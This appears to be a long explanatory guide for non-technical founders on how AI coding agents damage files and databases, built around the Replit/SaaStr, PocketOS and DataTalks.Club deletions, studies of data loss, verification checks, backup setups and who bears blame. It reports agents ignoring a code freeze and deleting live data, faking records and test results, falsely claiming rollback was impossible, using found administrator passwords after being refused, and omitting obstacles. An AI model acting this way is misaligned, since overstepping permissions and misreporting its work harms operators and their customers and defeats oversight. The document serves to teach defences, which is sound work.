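The study of file damage, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, covers 290 public reports, of which 158 described confirmed harm and 49 described an attack shown to work. For these 207 cases, the researchers recorded how the agent reacted, when the user noticed and whether the data was recovered. Each percentage below leaves out reports that lacked the relevant information.

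| Question | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had gone wrong | 68% |
| | Recognised the harm and apologised | 21% |
| | Gave a false account | 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately | 83% |
| | Later | 10% |
| | Never | 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily | 31% |
| | With substantial effort | 29% |
| | Only in part | 17% |
| | Not at all | 23% |

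The first group of figures is the most useful to the founder. In about four out of five cases, the agent's own messages would have given no honest warning. One agent wrote "No problems occurred" right after erasing a file. Others faked test results or claimed to have fixed bugs that were still there. The researchers call this lying, but public reports rarely show whether the agent had accurate information to withhold.

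The 83% is less reassuring than it looks because people report the damage they have noticed, so cases that nobody noticed are mostly missing from the sample. The 8% are in the sample only because security researchers reported them, typically after showing how an agent could silently leak passwords. Damage to files on one's own computer is probably also harder to notice than damage to rows in a rented database.

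A harmful change can look like a repair. In one report, an agent deleted code and the errors disappeared with it. Jason Lemkin, a founder who builds software with agents, writes in an article for his company, SaaStr, that an agent would tell him a problem was fixed when it had only switched off the broken part of the code.

The 207 cases all involve actual or demonstrated harm, so they don't show how often an ordinary closing message is false. The research group Transluce analysed the sessions collected by Baumann and colleagues, which are closer to everyday work, and found that the agent oversold its success in 1.8% of them. At that rate, the founder of the booking company, which runs five sessions a day, would receive such a message about every 11 days. Because most reports would be honest, the founder would more easily believe the false ones.

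Newer models still don't always mention the problems they run into. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that the two models took fewer improper actions than the previous model in simulated workplace tasks, but that in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Instructions that OpenAI added to Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

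An omission is harder to check than a false statement, because the founder has nothing to test. Suppose the agent couldn't find the company's price list and filled in likely prices for the deposits. The message "deposits now work" would be true but wouldn't mention the guessed prices. At the end of every task, the founder can ask what the agent couldn't find, what it skipped and whether it made up any data. The answers may be wrong, but the founder can check an answer such as "I used the price list from March".

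### The rollback that was supposed to be impossible

The best-known case of a wrong report from an agent comes from Lemkin. In July 2025 he was building an application for SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for people who start software companies. He was building it on Replit, a platform that hosts the software its agent writes.

The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) traces a user's project through his posts. On 12 July he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By 17 July he had spent $607.70 on top of his subscription in three and a half days, and called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. But the next day he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a test result.

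Lemkin found that the agent had deleted the live database. The database had held records of 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware reported that when he asked the agent whether it had deleted the database without permission during the freeze, it confirmed that it had.

The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. SaaStr writes that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze at the time, and that Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. The Register mentions the eleven warnings alongside a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with 4,000 invented people. In either account, the agent disobeyed an instruction that Lemkin had repeated many times.

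Lemkin had also assumed, as many non-experts would, that the preview and live versions of his application used separate databases, but they shared one. SaaStr says the agent ran its destructive commands after its database queries came back empty. The agent's explanation that it had panicked was no more reliable than the one at PocketOS.

Lemkin then asked about recovering the data. Replit had a rollback function, which returns an application to an earlier saved state. The agent told him that it had destroyed every version and that the rollback function didn't cover databases. On 19 July he wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

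Fortune reported that he recovered the data manually. That may not contradict his post, since he could have started the rollback by hand. His post is the more direct evidence.

The agent truthfully admitted the deletion, calling it "a catastrophic failure on my part", but its statement about the rollback was false. A reader would naturally believe both, because the admission makes the whole message seem frank. The agent needed to know about Replit's recovery functions to be right about the rollback, but not to admit the deletion. SaaStr itself reports that the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups and rollbacks, so the agent may have made the false statement out of ignorance, although Lemkin called it a lie.

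The correct answer was in Replit's public introductory documentation, which The Stack found described a rollback as reversing "any database changes". The same passage said that a rollback affects the development environment, so a careful reader might still have wondered about live data. The distinction didn't matter here because one database served both development and production. A founder who didn't know that could have tried the rollback or asked Replit's support staff.

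Believing the agent's claim that the data was unrecoverable could have made the loss permanent. A founder who thinks the data is gone may start rebuilding it in the same database, or may do nothing while the recovery period for soft-deleted data runs out. So a founder whose agent says nothing can be recovered should check with the hosting provider at once.

On 20 July, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible", and that Replit had begun automatically separating development databases from production ones. NDTV reports that he also promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation.

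Lemkin later told Fortune that the same things would have gone wrong even if he had known how often AI makes false statements, but that he would have challenged what the agent told him. Operators can do this without knowing how to program.

### Looking through a second customer's eyes

Lemkin kept building on Replit and later wrote a SaaStr article for other founders on how he checks his applications without reading code. One check is to sign in as one user and change the web address to try to reach another user's data.

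At the booking company, the founder would create two test customers, Anna and Ben, on the live service, book a haircut as Anna, and copy the address of the page that shows her booking. The founder would then sign in as Ben in a private browser window and open that address. If Anna's name and appointment appear, real customers can probably read each other's bookings too. The founder should then try the same address without signing in, and also try Anna's receipt and the page where she changes her phone number.

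The test takes perhaps ten minutes, and the founder can interpret a failure without an expert. They should run it on the live service because the access rules there may differ from those on staging.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because the page may hide the booking from Ben while the database still returns it to anyone who requests it directly, as in the Lovable applications. The founder could also overlook a page, such as an old export for the accountant. Checking the direct route is a small, well-defined job that the founder can pay someone technical to do, by sending the database a request as Ben for Anna's record.

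### Counting what should still be there

Before the agent archives last year's bookings, the founder can write down how many bookings the calendar holds. Suppose it holds 42,000, and afterwards the calendar has 27,800 and the archive has 14,200. The total is unchanged, so no booking has been lost. The founder should do this after closing time, since new bookings would change the total, and read the numbers in the hosting provider's dashboard instead of asking the agent for them.

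The count has to come from the database that the live application uses. Replit publishes steps for finding out which one that is. One step is to check the application's stored passwords for a second database and, if there is one, ask the agent which database the code reads. The founder is then relying on the agent's word again. A more independent test is to make a booking for Anna on the live page and see whether the count goes up by one.

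The number of records can stay the same even when the records are wrong. This happens if the agent moves every appointment by an hour, or if it deletes 300 real bookings and creates 300 invented ones. Lemkin's 4,000 fictional people show that agents do invent records. In the file study, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, overwriting accounted for 44% of the cases and deletion for 39%. An overwritten file still appears in the list under its old name, so the file count doesn't change.

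The founder can catch some of this by comparing totals that depend on the contents, such as the sum of all payments in March. They can also print a random list of 20 bookings before the agent starts and look each one up afterwards. If the agent has damaged one booking in ten, the list has about an 88% chance of including at least one damaged booking, but that chance is only about 2% if the agent has damaged one in 1,000.

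### Walking through the service

A change to one part of the software can break another part that seems unrelated, because the two share code. Programmers call this a regression. SaaStr reports that Lemkin spends 30 minutes clicking through the whole application after every significant change. For the booking service, the founder would book, pay, cancel and wait for the confirmation email, and also try the service on a phone. The founder should repeat the same checks each time, because checking only what the agent says it changed will miss what it changed by accident.

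Clicking through the service can't test how it will perform under heavy use. Lemkin launched a feature to 275,000 users after it had worked perfectly in development, and it crashed because nobody had tried it with realistic amounts of data.

An automatic health check can repeat part of the walk. SaaStr runs one every six hours that tries tasks such as signing up and signing in, then sends a report. Lemkin suggests asking the agent to build one. The health check can also fail unnoticed, either by no longer running or by reporting success without testing anything. The founder should have it report every day, even when all is well, so that a missing report signals a problem. They can also test it by breaking something on staging, such as the booking button, and checking whether the report changes.

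Backups need a separate check because nobody uses them day to day. The founder can check the date and size of the newest one in the hosting provider's list of backups. A missing or tiny backup is an obvious fault, but a recent one of plausible size may still be incomplete, and the only way to find out is to restore it.

### Scanners

A scanner is a program that looks for known weaknesses. Some test a live site from the outside, while others, like Semgrep, search the code. The founder can use either kind without reading the code, and the results of a scan from the outside don't depend on the agent's account of its work.

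Interpreting the results is harder. In the code that Baumann and colleagues scanned, a third of the findings concerned build scripts and would mean nothing to the founder. A founder who asks the agent to fix everything on a long list will get many changes they can't judge, any of which could break something that works. A better approach is to ask the agent whether a stranger could use each finding to read or change a customer's data, and to have it show how. The founder can then deal with the findings that expose customer data first.

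Scanners are weakest at checking rules specific to one business. At the booking company, a mother is allowed to see her son's appointments, but a customer is not allowed to see those of a stranger who shares her surname. No general list of dangerous patterns includes that rule. A clean result means only that the scanner found none of the faults it checks for, so the founder still needs to run the test with Anna and Ben.

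### A second agent as reviewer

An agent in a fresh session can read all the code the founder can't. The founder could give it the original request and the list of what must not change, then ask it to find where the finished work doesn't meet either one. It should have read-only access so that it can't make more unsupervised changes during the review.

As with a second opinion on a single command, a review is less useful if the two agents make the same mistakes. The chance that a fault gets past both is the chance that the first agent creates it, multiplied by the chance that the second then misses it. Suppose the first agent leaves a fault in 10% of its changes and the reviewer misses 20% of faults in general. If their errors are independent, faults remain in 2% of changes. But if the reviewer misses 80% of the particular faults that the first agent leaves, they remain in 8% of changes.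 In that case, the review makes the founder more confident but removes few of the faults.

Errors overlapped similarly in Anthropic's permission experiment, where the human testers did worst on the commands the classifier missed. Two copies of the same model are probably more alike than a person and a classifier. Even models from different companies can make the same error when it comes from the request. If the founder never mentioned that customers mustn't see each other's bookings, neither agent has been told to check for it. Jha and colleagues note that most of the defences proposed for vibe coding rely on a model's judgement, so they share this weakness with a founder's improvised review.

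The founder can reduce the overlap by using a model from another company and withholding the first agent's closing message. The reviewer should get a record of what changed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes a file system that shows an agent the effects of each command and lets it reverse them. Agents were given 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, and they noticed and undid the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked like part of the job. The system doesn't cover remote databases, but the result suggests that agents can often recognise damage when shown evidence of it.

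A founder can also test the reviewer directly. On staging, with made-up customers, they ask one agent to remove the rule that keeps customers' bookings apart. Then they ask the reviewer for a general security check without mentioning the rule. They can also run the scanner on the same copy. If both miss the fault, the founder has learned not to rely on either for this risk. If they find it, that is weaker evidence that they are reliable, because a deliberately removed rule may be easier to spot than an accidental mistake. The founder should delete the altered copy afterwards so that it never reaches production.

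For a service that stores payment data or sensitive personal details, a person should look for the faults that these checks miss. SaaStr puts the usual price of a professional security audit at $5,000 to $15,000, which is a lot for a company with 40 bookings a day. An audit also covers only the version the auditor sees, and an agent can make part of it out of date by deploying a change the next morning. The founder would therefore get the most from an audit just before a period with few changes, and should repeat the cheaper checks after every release.

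## Keeping losses small and restoring data

Restoring a backup takes much less judgement than approving a command or checking a report, both of which require the founder to judge the agent's work. If last night's copy of the bookings is intact, the founder can restore them without knowing which command deleted them or why the agent ran it.

Non-expert operators should expect to need backups, because many dangerous tasks look ordinary. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) studied public reports of incidents with AI agents. In 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm, nobody had attacked the agent. It had done its assigned task but missed an ordinary hazard, such as a database shared with the live site.

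A backup helps only if it is stored where the agent can't delete it, the founder knows how old it is, and someone has tried restoring it. The copy Crane fell back on at PocketOS was three months old.

### Snapshots, change logs and soft deletes

A snapshot is a backup of the whole database at one moment. Restoring it can reverse any kind of damage to the data, including overwritten records, but it also erases all changes made after the snapshot.

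A change log records each change to the database in order. An engineer or the hosting provider can use a snapshot and the log of later changes to rebuild the database as it stood at a chosen time. This is called point-in-time recovery. If the agent moves every appointment by an hour at 15:12, the founder can ask for the database as it was at 15:11, and only the bookings made after that will be missing.

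A soft delete is the easiest option for a non-expert, because the founder only has to press a button before the waiting period ends. But it only reverses deletions, usually of something large such as a table or a volume, so it can't correct 300 bookings that now have the wrong time.

Many agent programs also have an undo function, which a founder might mistake for a backup. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, collected 128 public reports of people using recovery features in 38 agent products. Only 19 described a full recovery. Functions that roll back the agent's changes fully recovered the work in one of 15 reports, and in one case the undo command also erased the user's unsaved work. Most of the evidence comes from bug reports, which people write when something breaks, so these figures aren't failure rates. Records of what the agent had done were more useful. None of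 the 25 reports about them described a failure, so the founder should save the transcript of any session that goes wrong.

### What databases can undo by default

*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, November 2026) reports the most detailed measurements so far of what survives such a mistake. The researchers built an imaginary shop with production and staging data, and marked every 50th production record as protected. They counted a loss as permanent if protected records were still missing or wrongly altered after they had tried whatever undo the database offered.

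In the first part of the study, which involved no AI, a script made 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or changing every record at once, on four database programs (PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite). Not every mistake was possible on every program, which left 80 combinations. With no backup prepared, 68 of them permanently destroyed protected records. With the minimum backup setup described in each program's documentation, none did. That setup was a copy of the database file for SQLite, and a full copy plus the change log for the others.

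This is good evidence that the documented instructions work. It doesn't show how much a real company would lose, because the researchers made each backup just before the mistake and no customer changed anything in between.

In the second part, six small open-weight models (which anyone can download) worked as agents on nine database programs, in 9,468 trials. The tasks contained hazards that the prompts didn't mention. In one task, the agent was told that the disk was 95% full and asked to free some space. Nobody had prepared a backup, so only each program's default protections could help. The table covers the main comparison, which had 432 trials per program and setting. The limited account follows the usual advice to give users only the permissions their work needs. On most programs, it could change and delete single records but not remove whole tables.

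| Database program | Permanent loss, default settings | Of these, original records lost | Permanent loss, limited account | Of these, original records lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 17 | 16 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 14 | 16 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 48 | 1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 21 | 22 | 21 |
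| MySQL | 66 | 31 | 30 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | 27 | not applicable | not applicable |

With default settings, the rate of permanent loss ranged from zero on Cassandra to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. Cassandra's rate was zero because it takes a snapshot before anyone empties or drops a table, not because its agents were more careful. They damaged protected records in 62 trials, and the snapshots restored the records in all 62. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes. The researchers ran the recovery within seconds, but a founder who was cutting hair at the time would probably be too late.

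In 215 of the 392 trials with permanent loss under default settings, the agent destroyed only a backup copy of the orders, which was stored in the same database as the originals. Usually it was following instructions: one task told it to remove every table not on a list, and the list omitted the backup. In the disk space task, agents also deleted the backup because it was the easiest thing to do without. No customer records were lost in these trials, but the shop would have had no backup to restore the orders from if a later accident destroyed the originals.

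The limited account prevented the loss of original records on Valkey and Kafka, where it blocked the commands that had caused nearly all such losses. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, one of which the booking service probably uses, it mainly protected the backup copy. Losses of original records hardly changed there, because an application must be able to delete single records, so the account allows this. After being refused a command to empty a table, some agents went on to delete rows from the same table.

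The agents' reports were a poor guide to what needed restoring. In at least 149 of the 739 trials with damage (20%), the agent left no usable account of the damage, mostly because it reached its turn limit before writing one. Kaya and colleagues instead advise operators to compare the data from before and after the task. The founder already has the earlier record counts, payment totals and printed list of bookings to compare against.

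The researchers tested small models, not the leading ones or any commercial agent product, which may make fewer of these mistakes. Permanent loss varied as much between the four main models (3.0% to 16.8%) as between databases. MySQL keeps a change log by default, but the researchers loaded the data with the log switched off and cleared it before each trial, so more data might be recoverable on a real MySQL server. On Valkey, they put the production data in the database that every connection opens by default. In 23 of the 57 Valkey losses, the agent emptied production by running a command meant for staging without switching databases first.

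The researchers registered their plan in advance but added several analyses after seeing the first results, including the recovery tests on Cassandra and ClickHouse, the separate count of original records and the corrected figure of 20%. They also disclosed that they make a database tool, LibreDB Studio. These issues affect the scripted part of the study least, and that part supports the most important recommendation for the founder, which is to switch on the documented backup and its change log.

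### The DataTalks.Club deletion

The founder might expect a skilled operator to have usable backups. Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, a community for people learning to work with data, and hosts its course platform on servers rented from Amazon's AWS. He manages the servers with Terraform, a program that builds servers and databases from a written description and can also remove them. He says he teaches Terraform in Rootly's interview with him about what happened, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

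In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev (2026) describes using Claude Code and Terraform to move a website to AWS on the evening of 26 February 2026. To save perhaps $5 to $10 a month, he had put it in the same Terraform setup as the course platform, against Claude's advice to keep the two apart.

Terraform lists what it has built in a state file. Grigorev had recently changed computers and left that file on the old one, so Terraform had no record of the existing servers and began building everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the agent and told it to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the Terraform folder from his old computer so that the agent could compare the new resources with the original ones.

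Grigorev didn't notice that the agent had unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production system. The agent then proposed "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything listed in the state file, as a cleaner way to delete the duplicates. This seemed logical to him, so he let the agent run it. The command deleted the production servers and a database holding two and a half years of students' work.

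The automatic snapshots disappeared with the database. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his AWS bill, and got an answer in about 40 minutes. AWS found a snapshot that he couldn't see in his account and restored the database from it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone contained 1,943,200 rows.

Fortune (2026) traced the deletion to a small setup mistake on a new laptop. Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he assumed existed but had never fully tested restoring. His expertise helped him spot the duplicates and know where to look for snapshots, whereas the founder would probably have missed the first warning. But it didn't save the data, because one command could remove both the database and its snapshots.

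Kaya and colleagues point out that the data survived here, as it did at SaaStr and PocketOS, because of a layer the agent couldn't reach. In all three cases the hosting provider controlled that layer. Grigorev hadn't known that AWS still had a copy, and for a while he thought the data might be gone for good. A founder who plans to rely on such a copy should ask the provider whether it exists and how long the provider keeps it.

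Afterwards Grigorev made backups that Terraform doesn't manage and switched on deletion protection. He also automated a nightly restore test. A program builds a new database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and counts the records in one table. It then stops the new database and deletes the one from the day before.

### The lost television season

Another story about an agent and a missing backup spread widely in October 2026, but its account of the cause is doubtful. The Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that a production company had given an AI agent access to the server holding the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, and that the agent had deleted the whole edit a month before the premiere. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarised the report and added that the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a technical breakdown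 but did not know of any AI involvement.

The next day, Tom's Hardware repeated the claim about the agent in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. The article also reported that TV4 had investigated and blamed "the human factor". *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reports that TV4 found that human error had deleted the show with no AI involved, and that TV4's programme director said a backup had failed.

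TV4 confirmed the lost edit, the failed backup and a delay to 2027. The claims about the agent's role come from unnamed sources, and TV4's findings contradict them. TV4 was investigating its own programme, so its account isn't independent, but it is more specific than the original claim. Wang and colleagues compared 253 reported agent incidents with the most detailed sources they could find, and this was one of only two reports that conflicted with those sources.

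The raw footage survived, so the editors can cut the season again. The booking company's equivalent is its confirmation emails and payment records. PocketOS's customers used records like these to rebuild their reservations. The founder can also have the service send a copy of every confirmation to a mailbox that the agent can't open. If the database and all its backups disappeared, the founder would still have a list of who is coming and when.

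### How many bookings the company would lose

The number of bookings lost is roughly the number made per day multiplied by the age of the backup copy in days. Suppose the company takes 40 bookings a day, spread evenly between 9 a.m. and 7 p.m., and the agent empties the database at a random moment in those hours. Re-entering a booking from its confirmation email might take ten minutes, including a call to the customer if something is unclear.

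| Newest usable copy | Bookings lost on average | Most it could lose | Time to re-enter the average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly | 2 | 4 | 20 minutes |
| Nightly, after closing | 20 | 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Three months old | About 3,600 | About 3,640 | About 600 hours |

Hourly copies would save the founder about three hours of work per accident compared with nightly ones. They are worth having if the provider charges little for them, but nightly copies already prevent most of the loss. With the three-month-old copy, most of the missing appointments have already taken place, so the founder could re-enter those later. If customers book two weeks ahead on average, about 560 of the missing appointments are still to come, and re-entering them would take about 93 hours.

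These figures assume that the founder notices at once. Suppose the agent deletes 300 real bookings on Tuesday, mistaking them for duplicates, and the founder finds out on Saturday. Friday night's copy doesn't contain them but Monday night's does, so the company has to keep older copies as well as the newest one. Replacing the live database with Monday's copy, however, would erase the 160 bookings customers made from Tuesday to Friday, plus any from Saturday.

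The founder also needs to restore the older copy next to the live database and move only the missing bookings across. In an experiment with text files, *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) found that restoring a whole saved file always erased what a colleague had written since. Merging the two versions kept both people's work when they had changed different paragraphs, but left overlapping changes for someone to resolve. At the booking company, an overlap would be a deleted appointment whose time another customer has since taken. The founder can resolve that better than an engineer can, by phoning one of the two customers.

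A monthly restore test that takes the founder an hour adds up to 12 hours a year, plus a small charge for running a second database during each test. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the company loses data. At the made-up rate of one destructive session in 1,000, a company that runs five sessions a day would have about 1.8 losses a year. If each loss sets the company back 93 hours without a working backup, monthly testing saves time if it prevents more than about 7% of restores from failing. With one loss every five years, the threshold would be 64%, and testing every three months would make more sense.

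This comparison leaves out data that nobody could re-enter, such as payment records the accountant still needs. It also treats all tests as equally valuable, but the first is probably the most valuable because it can reveal that the backup has never worked.

### A minimum setup the founder can check

Someone technical may have to set up parts of this, such as the nightly export, but the founder can check each part without help.

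| What to set up | How the founder can check it |
|---|---|
| Automatic backups at the hosting provider, with point-in-time recovery if the provider offers it | The provider's dashboard shows the latest moment the founder could go back to |
| A nightly export to an account at a different company, with a login that is on no machine the agent uses | The agent, asked to list the files there, can't get in |
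| Daily copies from the past 30 days | The oldest file in the list is about a month old |
| A copy of every confirmation email in a separate mailbox | This morning's bookings are there |
| A restore test, monthly or every three months | The restored copy contains a booking from the day before the backup |

The export needs a login to deliver its files, and the agent may be able to find that login too. The login should therefore allow adding files but not deleting or replacing them, and the founder can ask the technical person to demonstrate this. Hiding the login in the service's settings or database isn't enough. In the database study, agents with a limited account came across an administrator's password in 106 trials and used it in 24 of them, mostly after the database had refused a command.

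To test the backup, the founder restores it into a new, empty database, never over the live one. They then compare the number of bookings with the number they wrote down on the evening of the backup, and look up a few customers they remember. They should note how long the restore took, because the booking page would be offline for at least that long in a real emergency. The test database contains real customers' details, so the founder should delete it afterwards, checking its name twice before doing so.

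It is also worth writing the steps for an emergency on paper while nothing is wrong:

1. Stop the agent and take the booking page offline.
2. Ask the hosting provider's support staff which copies exist and when they expire.
3. Save a copy of the damaged database before changing anything, since it holds the newest bookings.
4. Restore the backup into a new database and compare the two.

The paper should include the provider's contact details for support and the response time of the company's current support plan. Grigorev learned at midnight that he needed a better plan. The founder can decide in advance whether faster help is worth the extra cost.

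### What a backup can't undo

Waghmare and Sufi say that a person can fully reverse a change only if no outsider has seen, received or acted on it. If the agent left every customer's bookings open to strangers for an afternoon, restoring the database from a backup wouldn't remove any copies those strangers had made. The founder would have to block the public access, replace any exposed passwords and tokens, and find out whose details were visible.

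Restoring data doesn't undo messages or payments. If the agent emailed 40 customers the wrong time, the operator has to write to them again. If it charged deposits twice, the payment company still has the extra money after the restore, and someone has to refund it. Hapuarachchi found no agent product that could reverse these outside effects by itself.

Restoring a backup can also cause new errors. A reminder sent after the backup was made will appear unsent in the restored database, so the service may send it again. The founder should keep outgoing messages and charges switched off until someone has compared the restored bookings with the email and payment records. Customer details deleted on request since the backup will also reappear, so the founder needs a list of those requests, stored elsewhere, to delete them again.

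Some of the agent's changes may survive the restore. When Kaya and colleagues restored MySQL and MariaDB from a copy of the shop's data, an administrator account that one of the scripted mistakes had created was still there. Before the booking page goes back online, the founder should ask the provider or an engineer to list every account that can open the database and remove any that nobody recognises.

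## Deciding who is responsible for a loss

Restoring a backup recovers most of the bookings, but someone still has to take responsibility for the rest. Suppose the booking company's agent empties the live database at noon on a Friday, and the founder restores Thursday night's copy. The 12 bookings made on Friday morning are missing. One was a bride's Saturday hair appointment, and another customer has since taken her slot. The bride pays a different salon twice the price and wants the company to pay the difference.

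Responsibility for a loss can mean four things. Causal responsibility lies with those whose actions or omissions led to the loss. Moral responsibility lies with those who deserve blame, given what each person knew and could have done. Contractual responsibility depends on what the parties promised each other. Legal responsibility, or liability, lies with anyone a court can order to pay, which may include a company that broke no promise and did nothing blameworthy.

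The party that caused a loss, the party at fault and the party that owes compensation are often different. The agent caused the deletion, but it can't pay the bride. The founder may owe her money even if a careful person would have made the same mistake. The hosting provider may deserve blame for a confusing design and still owe the founder nothing under their contract.

| Party | At PocketOS | What it decided before the loss |
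|---|---|---|
| Operator | PocketOS, run by Jer Crane | Which tools to use, where to keep the token, what to back up |
| Agent vendor | The maker of Cursor | Which actions the agent program blocks or asks about |
| Model vendor | Anthropic | How it trained the model to behave when a task goes wrong |
| Hosting provider | Railway | What each token allows and how deletion works |
| The operator's customers | Car rental companies | Only to use PocketOS |

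At the booking company, one supplier fills two of these roles, because Anthropic makes both Claude Code and the model it runs.

### The argument after PocketOS

Crane called the deletion "a Cursor failure, a Railway failure, and a backup-architecture failure". He expected vendors to reply that he should have used a better model, so he stressed that he had paid for Anthropic's flagship model and written explicit safety rules. Cursor's documentation advertised guardrails that can stop commands from destroying production environments. He also listed earlier failures, including one in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent kept running commands.

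Crane thought Railway's failures were arguably worse, because they came from its design and so affected every customer with live data on Railway. He pointed out that Railway had promoted its connection for AI agents the day before the deletion. He left Anthropic's share of the responsibility for a later post, and he listed no failures by PocketOS.

Crane's post had 6.5 million views, according to *Vibe coding killed PocketOS's database, not the AI* (Boran, 2026). The most widely shared reply called the deletion "100% this guy's fault". A French news site put a translation of that line in its headline, *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026).

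Goudet Alvim (2026) took the same position in *Bad Vibes*, arguing that PocketOS had trusted an untrustworthy system and failed to set the limits that would have made it safe. He asked why the agent could read the file containing the token. PocketOS could have run the agent under a separate user account, or built a program between its staff and Railway to enforce the company's rules. He also mocked Crane's demand for a confirmation step, because an API takes requests from programs and there is no person there to confirm them. But he largely agreed that Railway should offer narrower tokens, and he accepted Crane's complaint about the backups.

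Goudet Alvim is right that an API can't easily ask for confirmation, but this doesn't excuse Railway's design, because the 48-hour delay on deletions that Railway introduced within days needs no confirmation. He also told Crane that the data was lost when Railway had restored it two days earlier. The precautions he recommends are sound advice for an engineer, but the booking company's founder has probably never heard of giving a program its own user account.

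Boran mostly agreed with the viral reply, although she accepted Crane's points about Railway's backups and Cursor's record. She said the accident was set up by someone who thought he could vibe code his way to success. There is little evidence that Crane was vibe coding. He had written rules for the agent and had it working in staging, and nothing in his post shows that he accepted code without reading it.

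The Daily WTF, a website that collects stories of programming disasters, blamed everyone involved, arguing that a disaster is never the fault of one person, tool or vendor. Its writer created a Railway token and confirmed that customers can't limit which actions it allows. The writer still added "a PocketOS failure" to Crane's list, because the company had not read the documentation on backups, had left a powerful key unsecured and had stopped making separate copies.

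The same article says that Cursor asks for approval before each action through a connected outside service unless the user has approved that service in advance. It suggests that PocketOS had turned this protection off, but Crane's post doesn't establish that. The rule also may not have applied, because the agent sent its request to Railway as an ordinary command instead of using Railway's connected tools.

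The Daily WTF's overall view fits the facts better than the viral reply does. The data would have survived if the agent had stopped to ask, if it had had no access to the token, or if Railway had delayed the deletion. A recent copy stored elsewhere would have kept the loss small. Several parties, including Crane, could each have prevented most of the harm, so Crane's failure to do so doesn't absolve the others.

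Railway itself did not blame Crane. Abdelwahab wrote that his criticism was not "a knock on agents or the people building with them". Tom's Hardware said his post appeared to admit some fault.

### What the agent's "confession" proves

In a written explanation, the agent listed its mistakes and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Crane treated the explanation as evidence against Cursor, calling it "the agent on the record, in writing".

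When Crane asked for an explanation, the program sent the model the conversation so far, including the safety rules and the agent's commands. The model then wrote a plausible answer to a question that implied it was at fault. An apology citing the rules was a likely answer whatever had caused the deletion. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* adds that earlier studies found agents can flatter and appease their users. The Daily WTF suggests that a leading question could get the model to confess to something it hadn't done.

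Some of the agent's statements may still be true. Railway's records can confirm which request it sent, and the settings can confirm which rules it had, but neither can confirm that it "guessed". At least one of its admissions also looks doubtful. The rule it quoted forbids destructive commands in Git, a program that keeps the history of a project's code. Deleting a volume is arguably worse, but it isn't a Git command, so the agent didn't break that rule as written.

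The confession also leaves out important causes, namely Railway's immediate deletions, the reach of the token and the loss of the backups with the volume. A reader who takes it as a full account will learn what the agent did but not the conditions that made the damage so severe.

The way people talk about agents can have the same effect. Crane wrote that the agent acted "entirely on its own initiative", and Abdelwahab compared it to a fictional AI that goes rogue. Such language is convenient for operators, and Fortune (2026) argues that it is also convenient for AI companies, because the public holds humans less responsible if it believes that agents act autonomously.

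Examining the whole chain of events is a better way to establish the causes. Ahmed (2026) reports that the AI scholar Kate Crawford wants an audit of the "agent train", an end-to-end account of what went wrong and who is responsible. The booking company's founder could start one by saving the session transcript, the agent's settings, the provider's log of requests and the details of the token before the repair begins, because the repair may overwrite some of them. An engineer could then recreate the deletion with made-up data and see which single change would have prevented it.

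### When the nearest person takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes a pattern in accidents with automated systems, in which a person with little control over the system takes the blame for its failure and so protects it. The term comes from a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators relied on a reading from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining pumps. Newspapers blamed the accident on human error.

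Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but they had acted on wrong information in a badly designed control room. Their managers had cut corners on testing valves and kept the plant running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Focusing on the operators hid the part that these managers, the designers and the regulators had played.

Part of this fits PocketOS. Nobody could have stepped in during the nine seconds the deletion took. Railway's dashboard was also misleading, like the full tank, because customers could undo deletions made there but not those made through the API.

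But the plant's operators had not designed the control room or set the maintenance budget, whereas Crane had chosen Cursor and Railway, created the token and relied on one company for his recent backups. He also owned the business that benefited from the time the agent saved. He had almost no control during the deletion but a great deal in the months before it, so the moral crumple zone explains only part of the blame he received.

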